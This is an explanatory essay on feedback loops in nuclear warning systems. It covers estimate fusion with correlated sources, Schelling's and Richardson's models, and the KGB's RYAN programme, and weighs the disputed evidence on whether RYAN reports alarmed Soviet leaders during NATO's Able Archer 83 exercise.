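*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. The usual rule gives a combined variance of 1/2, and covariance intersection gives 1. The actual variance of their average is (1 + *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. This is 1/2 if the errors are independent and 1 if one estimate is a copy of the other, which is the case covariance intersection assumes.

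Combining estimates can still help when each is more precise about a different quantity. Suppose one station estimates the submarine's east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 4, and another station does the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions, while treating the stations as independent would give 0.8. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, covariance intersection is guaranteed not to produce an overconfident estimate, whatever the true correlation.

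*State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats its inputs as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) finds the method's error bound very conservative in a numerical example. For a yes-or-no warning, the equivalent rule averages the strength of the reports instead of accumulating it, as ordinary multiplication does. Five copies of the fuelling report then leave the estimate at 3%, which is correct, but so do five independent sightings, which would justify 71%. An office that applied the rule to everything would not be misled by copies of the same report, but it would be dangerously slow to recognise a real attack.

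Tracing sources would not have helped on the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis. Paul Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an article adapted from his 1983 book on nuclear command, describes four reports that arrived together: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president's plane, the bomber had a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise. These explanations were separate, but people took the reports as related because they arrived at once. If the crisis also made observers readier to see an attack in each event, their errors were correlated even though they had not copied one another.

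### Fear of the other side's fear

Unlike the swans over Turkey, a rival government may respond to American alarm. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, asks whether such fears can compound between two governments that calculate correctly. In his basic model, the fears do not build up gradually.

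He gives peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake even when it has decided not to. If that chance is 20% for both, choosing peace is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, since the gains and losses from mistaken attacks cancel out. Choosing to attack is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so both choose peace and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. At 80%, peace is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack. Both switch to attacking once either side's chance passes 50%, so in this model fear either adds nothing to the initial danger or makes war certain.

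A gradual build-up needs players who respond to danger by becoming somewhat more likely to attack. A frightened burglar may do that, and so may a committee whose members have different thresholds. Schelling shows that an imperfect warning system can have the same effect even when the people in charge are rational.

At a given level of spending, a warning system that misses fewer real attacks tends to raise more false alarms, for example by mistaking a seagull for an attacking plane. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will usually demand less evidence before it retaliates, which raises its chance of launching by mistake. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival has reason to demand less evidence too.

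Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken launch is 1% plus *s* times the other side's chance. As in the one-line model of a warning office, the chances settle only if *s* is below 1. If *s* is 0.9, both reach 10%. In Schelling's general version, each side's curve has a slope, which is how much its own risk rises per unit rise in its rival's. The balance is stable if the product of the two slopes is below 1. That product is the loop gain from one government to the other and back.

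A government can also respond to a more alert rival by becoming more careful. Such a rival is harder to surprise, so a mistaken launch against it would have worse consequences, and this may outweigh the added fear.

Both sides could gain by agreeing to wait for more evidence. But neither can see how long the other's commanders would wait, and either might discover a breach only through a war. Schelling therefore suggests agreements on things both sides can observe. For example, each side might visibly limit its ability to launch a surprise attack, or the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system.

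### Alerts that set off alerts

In Schelling's model, governments respond to an estimated chance of attack, whereas in Bracken's account they respond to each other's visible precautions, often through procedures they set up years earlier. Both superpowers had connected their warning systems closely to their weapons, an arrangement Bracken calls *tight coupling*, so a small disturbance could spread through the whole system. In 1980 a failed 46-cent computer chip produced a false sign of attack. About a hundred B-52 bombers prepared for take-off, and the American Pacific commander's airborne command post left its base in Hawaii.

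The United States and the Soviet Union could also observe each other's alerts almost immediately, and Bracken concludes that their forces had in certain respects become "a single gigantic nuclear system". One side detects an ambiguous move and takes a precaution in case it is a threat. The other detects the precaution, interprets it as preparation for an attack and raises its own alert. Bracken compares the alerts of 1914 to ratchets because they moved Europe towards war and could not be reversed.

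The separate parts of this argument are better supported than the complete loop. In April 1978 two Soviet nuclear-missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft to show the Soviet Union that it had noticed. The Soviet Union apparently detected this by satellite or other means, and the submarines soon withdrew. This exchange of precautions ended after one round. NORAD and other commands also dealt safely with about 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982, and Bracken himself thinks that the risk of war from any single fault had fallen.

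His worry is about a crisis, when forces on high alert have relaxed their usual checks and many ambiguous events arrive together. For that he relies mostly on the analogy with 1914. (The nuclear case that people usually cite, NATO's exercise Able Archer 83, depends on disputed evidence about what Soviet leaders feared.)

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described mutual armament with two equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as

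d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The symbols are Richardson's, so *a* and *g* do not mean what they meant in the one-line model of a warning office:

- *x* and *y* are the arms levels of countries A and B, *t* is time, and d*x*/d*t* and d*y*/d*t* are the rates at which those levels change.
- *k* and *l* are the reaction terms. They measure how strongly A responds to B's arms, and B to A's.
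- *a* and *b* are the restraint terms. They measure how strongly each country's existing arms hold back further growth, which Richardson attributed to fatigue from the expense.
- *g* and *h* are the grievances of A and B, which push each country to arm whatever the other has.

At a balance, neither level is changing, so *ax* = *ky* + *g* and *by* = *lx* + *h*. Substituting *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*b* into the equation for *x* gives

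*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*),

and the same steps give *y* = (*ah* + *lg*) / (*ab* − *kl*).

To find out whether the countries return to this balance after a disturbance, let *u* and *v* be the distances of *x* and *y* from it. The grievances cancel, which leaves

d*u*/d*t* = *kv* − *au* and d*v*/d*t* = *lu* − *bv*.

Now look for disturbances that grow or shrink in proportion to e^(*λt*). They require (*λ* + *a*)(*λ* + *b*) = *kl*, or

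*λ*² + (*a* + *b*)*λ* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0.

When the restraint terms *a* and *b* and the reaction terms *k* and *l* are positive, both solutions are real. Their sum is −(*a* + *b*) and their product is *ab* − *kl*. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, the solutions have the same sign and a negative sum, so both are negative and every disturbance dies away. If *ab* is less than *kl*, one solution is positive and a disturbance will generally grow.

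The condition *ab* > *kl* is another limit on loop gain. One extra unit of arms in A eventually raises B's level by *l*/*b* units, which in turn raises A's by *kl*/(*ab*) units. The loop gain is therefore *kl*/(*ab*), which is below 1 exactly when *ab* > *kl*.

Suppose *a* and *b* are 0.5 a year, and the grievances *g* and *h* are 1 unit a year. Without any reaction, each country would settle at 2 units of arms. If the reaction terms *k* and *l* are 0.4, both settle at 10. If they are 0.6, both countries arm without limit and eventually double their arms about every seven years. Even countries that would rather disarm can race like this. If the reaction terms stay at 0.6 but both grievances are −1, two countries that start with more than 10 units each will race, and two that start with fewer will disarm.

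A delay in reacting can upset a balance that would otherwise hold. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, assume that each country responds to arms levels as they were some time ago. They prove that the balance is lost once the delay passes a threshold, even when *ab* > *kl*. This threshold is a third of what an earlier calculation had suggested. For the pair that settled at 10, their formula puts it at about 1.7 years. With a longer delay, arms levels swing up and down by growing amounts. The result depends on each country also responding late to the burden of its own arms. If only its response to the rival's arms were delayed, *ab* > *kl* would be enough to keep the balance for any delay.

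### What the equations leave out

Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The reaction terms are constants, so no government in the model ever notices the loop and decides to match its rival less closely. Nor can it ask the rival what a movement means. Schelling remarks that if the burglar and the householder could talk and check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would gain by cheating. (This assumes that both know the basic risk of a deliberate shot and that it is low enough.)

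The equations do not include a decision to go to war, so unlimited growth in arms could in principle end in bankruptcy instead. They also cover only two countries, and Smith points out that three may enter an arms race even when any two of them would reach a balance. For example, two countries with restraint of 0.5 and reaction of 0.4 reach a balance. With a third such country, each reacts to two rivals, for a combined reaction of 0.8, which is more than its restraint, and all three race.

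Richardson's model has a weak record of describing real military spending. Smith finds limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson took the exponential growth of spending before 1914 as support for his model. Domestic pressures or a common response to a third country could have produced the same curve, so the growth alone does not show that the rivals were reacting to each other.

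### An alarm that becomes partly true

If the watch office traced its five fuelling reports to one intercept, its estimate would return to 3%, and the rival's forces would not have changed. Tracing reports cannot undo an exchange of alerts, because the rival really has dispersed its aircraft and its commanders may now need less evidence before they launch. A competent observer should report both.

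A rival can take precautions without having decided to attack, so an alarm based on them is only partly true. The warning office has to consider how likely the precautions would be if the rival were only reacting. Suppose the rival goes on alert in 90% of the weeks in which it is preparing an attack and in 10% of other weeks. An alert then multiplies the odds that it is preparing an attack by 9, which raises the probability from a base rate of 1% to about 8%. But if a peaceful rival goes on alert 60% of the time after the office's own government does, the factor falls to 1.5 and the estimate to about 1.5%. To use the right factor, the office needs to know what its own forces did last week.

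Even 1.5% may be too low, because the government's alert may have frightened its rival into considering a first strike. If that raised the base rate from 1% to 5%, the chance of an attack given the same evidence would be about 7%.

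## The KGB's RYAN programme and its computer model

RYAN is the best-known historical case of a warning system whose own reports may have fed back into it. Accounts of it often confuse a computer model, with which the KGB scored Soviet strength against American strength, with a reporting programme, in which intelligence officers abroad looked for signs of a coming attack. RYAN abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and VRYAN adds the word for "surprise", but the names don't reliably distinguish the two. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA monograph, notes that a former KGB officer who worked on the reporting programme also called it VRYAN. Here VRYAN means the model and RYAN the reporting programme.

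### A score for Soviet strength

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), an originally top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the fullest public account of the model. US officials released it in 2015 with many passages blacked out, including parts of the pages on the model.

According to the Board, the KGB developed VRYAN in the mid-1970s and had it running in 1979. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, which ruled the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance between the two sides without such a model. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, which the software continually reassessed. A special KGB unit of about 200 people entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Board did not know what the individual elements were,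 but had heard that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War.

VRYAN gave the combined economic, military and political power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts thought that a score of 60 would keep the country safe from an American first strike and that 70 would leave a desirable margin. By 1984 the score was 45. Below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. Because the American value was fixed, growth in American power lowered the Soviet score. If Soviet power had stayed the same while American power grew by a third, a score of 60 would have fallen to 45.

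According to one passage, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. Censors blacked out the words before it, so readers can't tell who told the Americans this or how sure they were. The Board found nothing tying the model to military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results.

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be tempted to attack if it had decisive superiority. The VRYAN model estimated how close the United States was to that superiority, but it did not test the assumption or track preparations for war. A weakening Soviet economy could lower the score even if the United States was making no such preparations.

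The score was probably less exposed to a collection loop than a count of sightings would be, because a figure such as currency reserves does not change with the reader's anxiety. The score may also have included elements that depended on how hard the KGB searched, such as the number of American weapons programmes it knew about, but the list of elements is not public.

The Board filled some of the gaps with American calculations. Simulations meant to approximate VRYAN suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. This result is an estimate of what the Soviet model would have shown, and it covers only a missile exchange, whereas the Soviet model reportedly assessed whole economies.

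### Orders to the stations

The reporting programme began in May 1981, when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the chairman of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, addressed a closed meeting of KGB officers. According to Fischer, Andropov told them that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and that the KGB would join military intelligence in watching for it. (East German notes discussed by Schaefer and colleagues show that the meeting also dealt with threats inside the Soviet bloc, under a general order to "allow no surprises".)

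KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some other countries received their first requirements that November. In January 1982 the Centre, the KGB's headquarters in Moscow, told the stations on alert to give RYAN high priority in their plans for the year. In March it sent the officer who coordinated these requirements to Washington to oversee the work there.

A telegram of February 1983 to the London station made the search a permanent assignment, with seven immediate tasks and thirteen prospective ones. Officers had to identify places for evacuation and shelter, find out how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the sites where officials made nuclear decisions and where forces stored nuclear weapons. They also had to watch the decision-makers, lines of communication, the heads of churches and banks, the security services and military installations.

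Gordievsky supplied the telegram, and the book he published with the historian Christopher Andrew reproduces only its first page in facsimile. The rest appears in English translation, without the Russian text needed to check it. Schaefer and colleagues point out that the KGB's annual reports for 1981 and 1982, along with Czechoslovak, Bulgarian and East German documents, help support his account.

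In October 1983, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, described a programme that was still unfinished to officers of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. According to the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), his directorate had seven binders of ideas and "thousands of characteristics" to consider, but the KGB had not settled where to assess the incoming information. Some stations, including the one in Bonn, had received a few assignments and reported on them every two weeks. Kryuchkov may have been understating the work to an ally. If he wasn't, people had been collecting signs for RYAN for nearly two years without an agreed place to combine them.

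In July 1984, the KGB created a division to handle RYAN for the whole organisation. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, recorded the details after talks in Berlin that August with Lev Shapkin, Kryuchkov's deputy. According to *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), a commission under the KGB's chairman set up the division. The KGB earmarked 300 posts for the programme, including 50 for the division. About 15 people would staff a duty desk around the clock. Others would track the indicators, judge whether events amounted to a crisis, and help to direct officers and informants abroad.

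The people who assessed the signs would therefore also influence who looked for them. A collection loop depends on that connection, but any competent warning office also needs it, and American doctrine called for it too.

### What the observers looked for

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) catalogues the signs behind the orders. It covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy, moving from broad measures to specific signs in each area. For instance, it lists extraordinary meetings of the US National Security Council, followed by separate entries for former presidents arriving in Washington and a large number of official cars in the White House car park. The economic signs include the mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat.

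The catalogue has about 250 numbered measures and signs. The better-known figure of 292 comes from the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) and apparently refers to the East German version of the catalogue, which the Stasi had agreed to match to the KGB's.

Many of the entries are sensible, since any warning office would want to know that an adversary was taking nuclear weapons out of storage or rushing submarines to sea. In the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, Nate Jones judges the full catalogue more rational than the shortened list that Gordievsky published. He notes that RYAN's watchers found the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. The CIA was also compiling a list of indicators for its own stations.

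Benjamin Fischer, writing in the same collection, is much more critical. He argues that some indicators, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle, mirrored how the Warsaw Pact would itself prepare for war. He thinks the scheme was better suited to the time before nuclear weapons, when states needed time to mobilise. He suggests that its designers may have been reusing lessons from the German invasion of 1941, and VRYAN's elements reportedly came from the same war. An American president could order a missile strike without first filling cold stores, so watching them was much more likely to produce a false alarm than a real warning.

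Fischer also criticises how the KGB and the Stasi interpreted NATO's defences. Agents inside NATO headquarters had given them detailed knowledge of its alert procedures, which existed to detect a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defence. The two services simply declared that this "crisis management" could also serve an attack. That may have been true, but they would have learned little from seeing NATO use these procedures, because NATO would use them whether it was planning an attack or feared one.

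Fischer found no evidence that either service ranked its indicators, gave them numerical weights or set a threshold at which the accumulated signs would indicate war.

The missing weights matter more because the entries overlap. An ordinary campaign for blood donors could match six of them: increased donation, a mass campaign, publicity for it, collection in the suburbs, more mobile units and extra staff. If the base rate of an attack is 1% and each sign alone would double the odds, counting the campaign once raises the probability to 2%, while counting it six times raises it to 39%. None of the documents shows how the KGB combined its entries, and a careful analyst would have recognised the six signs as one campaign.

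RYAN itself could trigger some of the signs in the catalogue. The KGB counted closer surveillance of Soviet staff, expulsions, and stronger countermeasures against Soviet technical intelligence as possible signs of an attack. According to Fischer, KGB officers abandoned their usual caution when collecting for RYAN. If Western security services noticed and began following them more closely, the officers would have had a new sign to report, and the report would have been accurate. This is an inference from the catalogue's wording, and no recorded case supports it.

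The indicators that the Stasi proposed adding in 1986 made positives with harmless causes even more likely. One was Western services redirecting their agents towards "so-called indicator areas", so NATO would have looked more aggressive for using its agents as RYAN did. Another was an effort to keep to normal routine when other events suggested that activity should increase. Others counted a change in either direction, such as more or less transit travel between West Germany and West Berlin. If a harmless rise in traffic occurs in 5% of weeks and a harmless fall in another 5%, an indicator that counts both will be positive in 10%.

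By the spring of 1986, the Stasi counted 226 of its 292 indicators, or 77%, as covered to some degree. Fischer found it unclear whether this was good news or bad, but the rest of the report suggests that it was neither, and that an indicator was "covered" if the Stasi had some way of watching it. The main gaps were in watching the West's political and military leaders, and the Stasi had no reliable check on Western strategic nuclear forces. Its coverage was therefore weakest where a clear observation would have been most informative. It was still collecting as many indicators as it could and had yet to decide which ones deserved priority.

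### Misleading signs

The officers running RYAN knew that indicators could mislead them. According to Wolf, Shapkin warned in the Berlin talks that the services could be deceived by the large number of Western measures and the indicators pointing to them. He thought it essential to obtain the West's own documents on preparing an attack, and wanted the services to fall back on indicators where they could not get these. He also wanted to limit the list to measures that were indispensable for a surprise nuclear attack.

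Shapkin's rule would have helped less than it appears to. The absence of a sign that must come before any attack is reassuring, but seeing the sign is informative only if it is rare in peacetime. If a step precedes every attack but also occurs in 20% of ordinary weeks, observing it raises the probability of an attack from 1% to only about 5%. In 1986 the Stasi was planning to identify unambiguous "key indicators", which would address the problem of signs that also occur in peacetime, but it had not yet done so.

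Shapkin also argued that missing signs should not be reassuring, because about a third of the West's nuclear forces were permanently at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily set off every measure on the list. For the imaginary watch office with 200 indicators, 10 positives were reassuring because a real attack would have produced about 60. They are not reassuring if a real attack might produce only a handful. An office that reasons this way has little reason to become less worried when signs are missing, though new signs can still make it more worried.

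The new division's procedures would also have made repeated reports hard to spot. Shapkin expected the allied services to need some overlap in coverage as a safeguard. Raw reports would reach the indicator desk without anything that could identify the source. An analyst there could not have told whether two reports came from the same agent, unless someone had checked before removing the identifying details.

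East Germany's Stasi called it a proven axiom that staff could evaluate unusual events only against continuous monitoring of the normal situation. Some later KGB reports include that kind of context. In a monthly summary, the KGB (1986) listed tighter policing in seven countries, including West Germany, France and Japan, and gave the threat of terrorism as the reason. In its report for November 1987, the KGB described activity in nearly every area covered by the indicators, but predicted a quieter December because NATO's annual exercises were ending. Neither passage reads as if the KGB had simply counted the signs and become alarmed. But both date from the Gorbachev years, when relations were improving, so they are weak evidence of how the Centre read its reports in 1983.

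### The vicious circle, link by link

Gordievsky called the cycle of doubtful reports, alarm in Moscow and new demands "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". The documents support some steps in this cycle much better than others.

There is no serious doubt that the KGB ordered its officers to look for signs of a surprise attack. The annual reports, the catalogue and the East German records all confirm the search, and the London telegram shows what one station had to do. Pressure also came from the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, who called it "most important" not to miss a real threat of a nuclear strike in a letter of September 1984 quoted by the History News Network. An officer reading that would know that the chairman worried more about missing an attack than about a false alarm.

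The claim that officers reported signs they did not believe rests on Gordievsky's account. The documents show that some stations had to report every two weeks in 1983, and that the 1984 instructions required monthly reports. Regular deadlines put pressure on officers to find something to write, but they don't show what the officers wrote. The monthly summaries in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues begin only in August 1986. The same collection quotes Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, who dismissed RYAN as regular reports that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Gordievsky and Bakatin could both be right if stations filed worrying details under a reassuring conclusion, or if practice changed during the 1980s.

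Two later precautions would have weakened this link. The KGB officers who briefed the East Germans in 1984 said that stations would receive one or two tasks in each of the five areas instead of the full list of indicators, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid boilerplate language. The Stasi largely concealed the purpose from its informants, and an informant who doesn't know what a sign is for has less reason to exaggerate it. However, the KGB's officers abroad received about five pages explaining RYAN, so the people writing the reports knew what the Centre feared.

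The Centre's alarm is harder to document. Gordievsky was in London and saw what Moscow sent out, but not how it assessed the reports it received. According to Fischer, Yuri Shvets, another former KGB officer, wrote that information from RYAN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. If so, it reached the leaders, though historians still disagree about whether it made them more afraid. Kryuchkov's remark that nobody had decided where to assess the material also casts some doubt on whether the Centre reacted promptly to each batch of reports.

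The Centre did ask for more collection. RYAN gained posts, its own division and a longer reach, and the Stasi undertook to select more officers abroad for the work before the end of 1984, in addition to those it already had in NATO countries. In a feedback loop, this demand would have resulted from what earlier collection had found, but the documents do not establish that it did. Wolf's note lists the complexity of the indicators and the need for constant monitoring and coordination as reasons for the new division, but no frightening reports from stations. Jones raises only the possibility that the KGB created the division because of false alerts during NATO's exercise in November 1983.

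RYAN also outlasted the tension that had produced it, and the KGB was still issuing RYAN summaries in April 1989. By then, Schaefer and colleagues observe, the routine had become self-sustaining. An organisation can keep collecting intelligence out of habit long after its fear has faded, so this persistence does not by itself show that the KGB's estimate of the threat was still inflating.

### The computer and the observers

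Fischer's finding that the catalogue had no weights is compatible with the Board's description of 40,000 weighted elements, because the Board was describing the model, not the catalogue. In the model, VRYAN, a weight presumably expressed how much a factor, such as oil reserves, contributed to a country's power. A weight in the catalogue would have expressed how much a sign, such as a full car park at the White House, raised the chance of an attack, so VRYAN's weights would not have helped anyone interpret the signs.

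None of these documents shows VRYAN's output determining what RYAN's observers looked for. The closest evidence of such a link is in Fischer's monograph. He writes that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to prepare an estimate of world trends, whose conclusion was that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. The intelligence alert followed in May. If he is right, the estimate may have helped to start the collection, but Brezhnev and Andropov still had to decide on it. Fischer's source for the estimate is a 1995 newspaper article, and he admits that the origins of the alert are unclear. Gordievsky said he had no first-hand knowledge of why the Politburo acted.

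Even a firm link of that kind would be only half of a feedback loop, because the observers' findings would also have had to enter the model and lower the Soviet score. The Board describes where some of the Soviet economic data came from but does not say whether the American data included RYAN reports.

The East German records give some reason to think the two efforts were separate. Shapkin headed the KGB institute that did most of the work on RYAN's concepts, yet Wolf's note of Shapkin's briefing in August 1984, five years after VRYAN supposedly came into use, does not mention a working model. Shapkin said the KGB was still planning research and purchases for evaluating RYAN reports by computer in real time. He also warned, from Soviet experience, that computer projects might never materialise if their designers had not solved the basic problems of logic, software and compatibility. (Schaefer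 and colleagues credit this warning to Wolf, but his note attributes it to Shapkin.) Two years later, the Stasi still had to work out a concept for using computers in early warning.

Secrecy could explain why Shapkin did not mention VRYAN, since allied services did not tell each other everything. It is also uncertain who ran the model. Gordievsky also described a large computer model that gave numbers and relative weights to military, economic and psychological factors, but he placed it in the Ministry of Defence. On the present evidence, any feedback loop ran through officials who read reports and issued new orders.

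## Did RYAN make Soviet leaders more afraid?

Historians disagree about nearly every part of the popular account of 1983, in which RYAN's reports frightened Soviet leaders so badly that they mistook a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. They disagree partly because they often treat several claims as one. The leaders may have been afraid for reasons other than RYAN. If RYAN did frighten them, a computer may have played no part in that. And even badly frightened leaders may not have been close to starting a war.

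### A rehearsal for nuclear war

Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practise decisions and messages and few troops move. It ran from 7 to 11 November 1983, at the end of a much larger series of NATO manoeuvres. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes the fictional scenario, in which Soviet troops had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replied with chemical weapons, then nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally an all-out attack.

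KGB officers had orders to watch for activity much like this NATO exercise. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quotes the instructions that reached the London station in February 1983. They described NATO's "nuclear consultations" as probably a stage of immediate preparation for an attack, and put the time between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike at 7 to 10 days. Czechoslovak military intelligence listed practicing these consultations as one of the exercise's three goals.

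The 1983 exercise also looked more like a real mobilisation than earlier ones had. In previous years the imaginary forces had been on general alert throughout, but this time messages raised them from normal readiness one stage at a time. Soviet planners had reason to distrust exercises, since they had used one in 1968 as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia.

NATO ran a similar exercise every year, however worried Moscow was, so any fear this one caused began as an ordinary false alarm. RYAN could have made that fear worse by priming Soviet leaders to misread the exercise or by producing extra reports once it had begun.

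### The case that RYAN fed the alarm

Gordievsky, the main witness, said the Centre sent its stations flash telegrams on 8 or 9 November (he could not recall which) about an alert at American bases. He concluded that Moscow thought the countdown to nuclear war might have begun. The Advisory Board describes a telegram of the same date ordering KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the bases and look for signs of an impending attack. Soviet military intelligence sent its stations similar messages.

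The Board also reports that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. From 4 to 10 November they suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They flew more than 36 intelligence flights, well above the number during earlier Able Archers. Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw the raised alert himself, so this part of the case does not depend on Gordievsky.

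However, the telegrams and the answers to them came too late to have prompted the alert. According to the Board, significant military preparations began on 20 October and the flights stopped on 4 November, several days before the telegrams. Earlier RYAN reports could still have contributed.

Later writers have overstated two of the Board's judgments. In one, the Board wrote that the leaders' reliance on the VRYAN model was probably a "major factor" in their perceptions of a surprise attack. This judgment concerns the computer model and the general danger of attack in those years, but Miles presents it as a judgment about RYAN and Able Archer.

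The Board also described a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' concern produced more reporting, which added to their anxiety. The passage describes early 1984, though Miles treats it as an account of how the alarm built up before the exercise. His evidence about November 1983 therefore doesn't refute the Board's claim.

The details from early 1984 are the best evidence of a feedback loop in RYAN. In March the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance", a format it had not used in over three years. A junior officer sent a second flash message after listening to the BBC. The Centre singled out the station's report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. Reports to Moscow did not give specific sources, and they often left out the context that would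 have shown how ordinary the events were.

The previous summer, two officers in London had complained to the head of the station that Moscow was wrong to think the United States was preparing for war. They thought the station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy the Centre. Yuri Shvets, who served at the Soviet embassy in Washington, offers some support for this. In a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled that Reagan's missile defence plan spared officers the need to "cut facts out of whole cloth".

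All this makes it likely that officers padded their reports and that the Centre encouraged them. The evidence does not cover the Politburo, and it comes largely from inside the London station, where Gordievsky worked, though censors have blacked out many of the Board's sources. That station often failed to send its compulsory fortnightly reports, so Moscow had to keep reminding it.

Nate Jones goes further than the Board. In a 2016 book of documents, quoted by Miles, he argues that the Soviets feared Able Archer "could potentially be an actual planned nuclear attack" and actively prepared for one. He relies on Gordievsky's description of RYAN and treats the program as a main reason for that fear. Miles objects that all but one of the book's documents are Western.

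The National Security Archive (2018), the research organisation where Jones worked, later published documents from the Soviet side. It holds that they support Gordievsky's description of RYAN and show that the Politburo and the General Staff were worried about war in autumn 1983. It also acknowledged that there was little Soviet evidence beyond the material Gordievsky had provided. Newspapers, diplomats and generals could also have alarmed the Politburo, so its worry does not show that RYAN was responsible.

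### The case against

Using East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, Miles found that RYAN was little more than a research and development project in November 1983. The Warsaw Pact's planners called it a "multi-year, complex scientific investigation" into the use of computers in intelligence analysis. A KGB research institute ran it, and until early 1985 officials regularly described it as a "problem" to solve, not an operation. In February 1983 Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, complained that its criteria were too narrow. A month before the November exercise, Kryuchkov told the Stasi that the central decisions had not yet been made. Miles concludes that nobody would have gone to war based on a system they did not yet trust.

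This nearly rules out the idea that a finished computer system raised the alarm in Moscow. It is weaker evidence against the idea that reports from officers abroad did so, because those reports had already started. From February 1983, the London station was under orders to report every two weeks, whether or not it had anything new. A misleading report can frighten a minister without passing through a computer.

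Miles also shows that the alarming account relies heavily on one source, Gordievsky. Gordievsky told his story, directly or through others, in a journalist's 1988 book, a 1990 history he wrote with Christopher Andrew, their collection of KGB documents, and his 1995 memoirs. Fischer's study for the CIA relied on published versions of his testimony to describe Moscow's response to the Able Archer exercise, and many later authors relied on one or another of these works. A reader who finds the story in five books may mistake one source for five, like an analyst who counts one radio intercept five times. None of the KGB documents Gordievsky published connects RYAN with Able Archer.

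No one has found the flash telegram in an archive, and KGB officers from the Washington embassy do not remember one. Their memories are weak evidence, because they would not have seen the telegram if the Centre sent it only to Western Europe, as the Board describes. Mark Kramer, another historian whom Miles cites, suggests that KGB sources passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misunderstood what he saw.

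If Soviet leaders had feared an attack in November 1983, someone would probably have mentioned it afterwards. Miles lists more than twenty Russian memoirs and histories that do not mention Able Archer. The same writers did discuss the South Korean airliner that Soviet forces shot down that September, so they were not generally reluctant to write about dangerous moments. Kryuchkov called the shootdown the most dangerous episode of the decade. Georgii Kornienko, then first deputy foreign minister, twice told interviewers that the Able Archer exercise never came to his attention.

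The Politburo's timetable also suggests that Able Archer caused little alarm among Soviet leaders. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic business. Andropov was too ill to leave his bed, and his security staff remembered no urgent visits from advisers.

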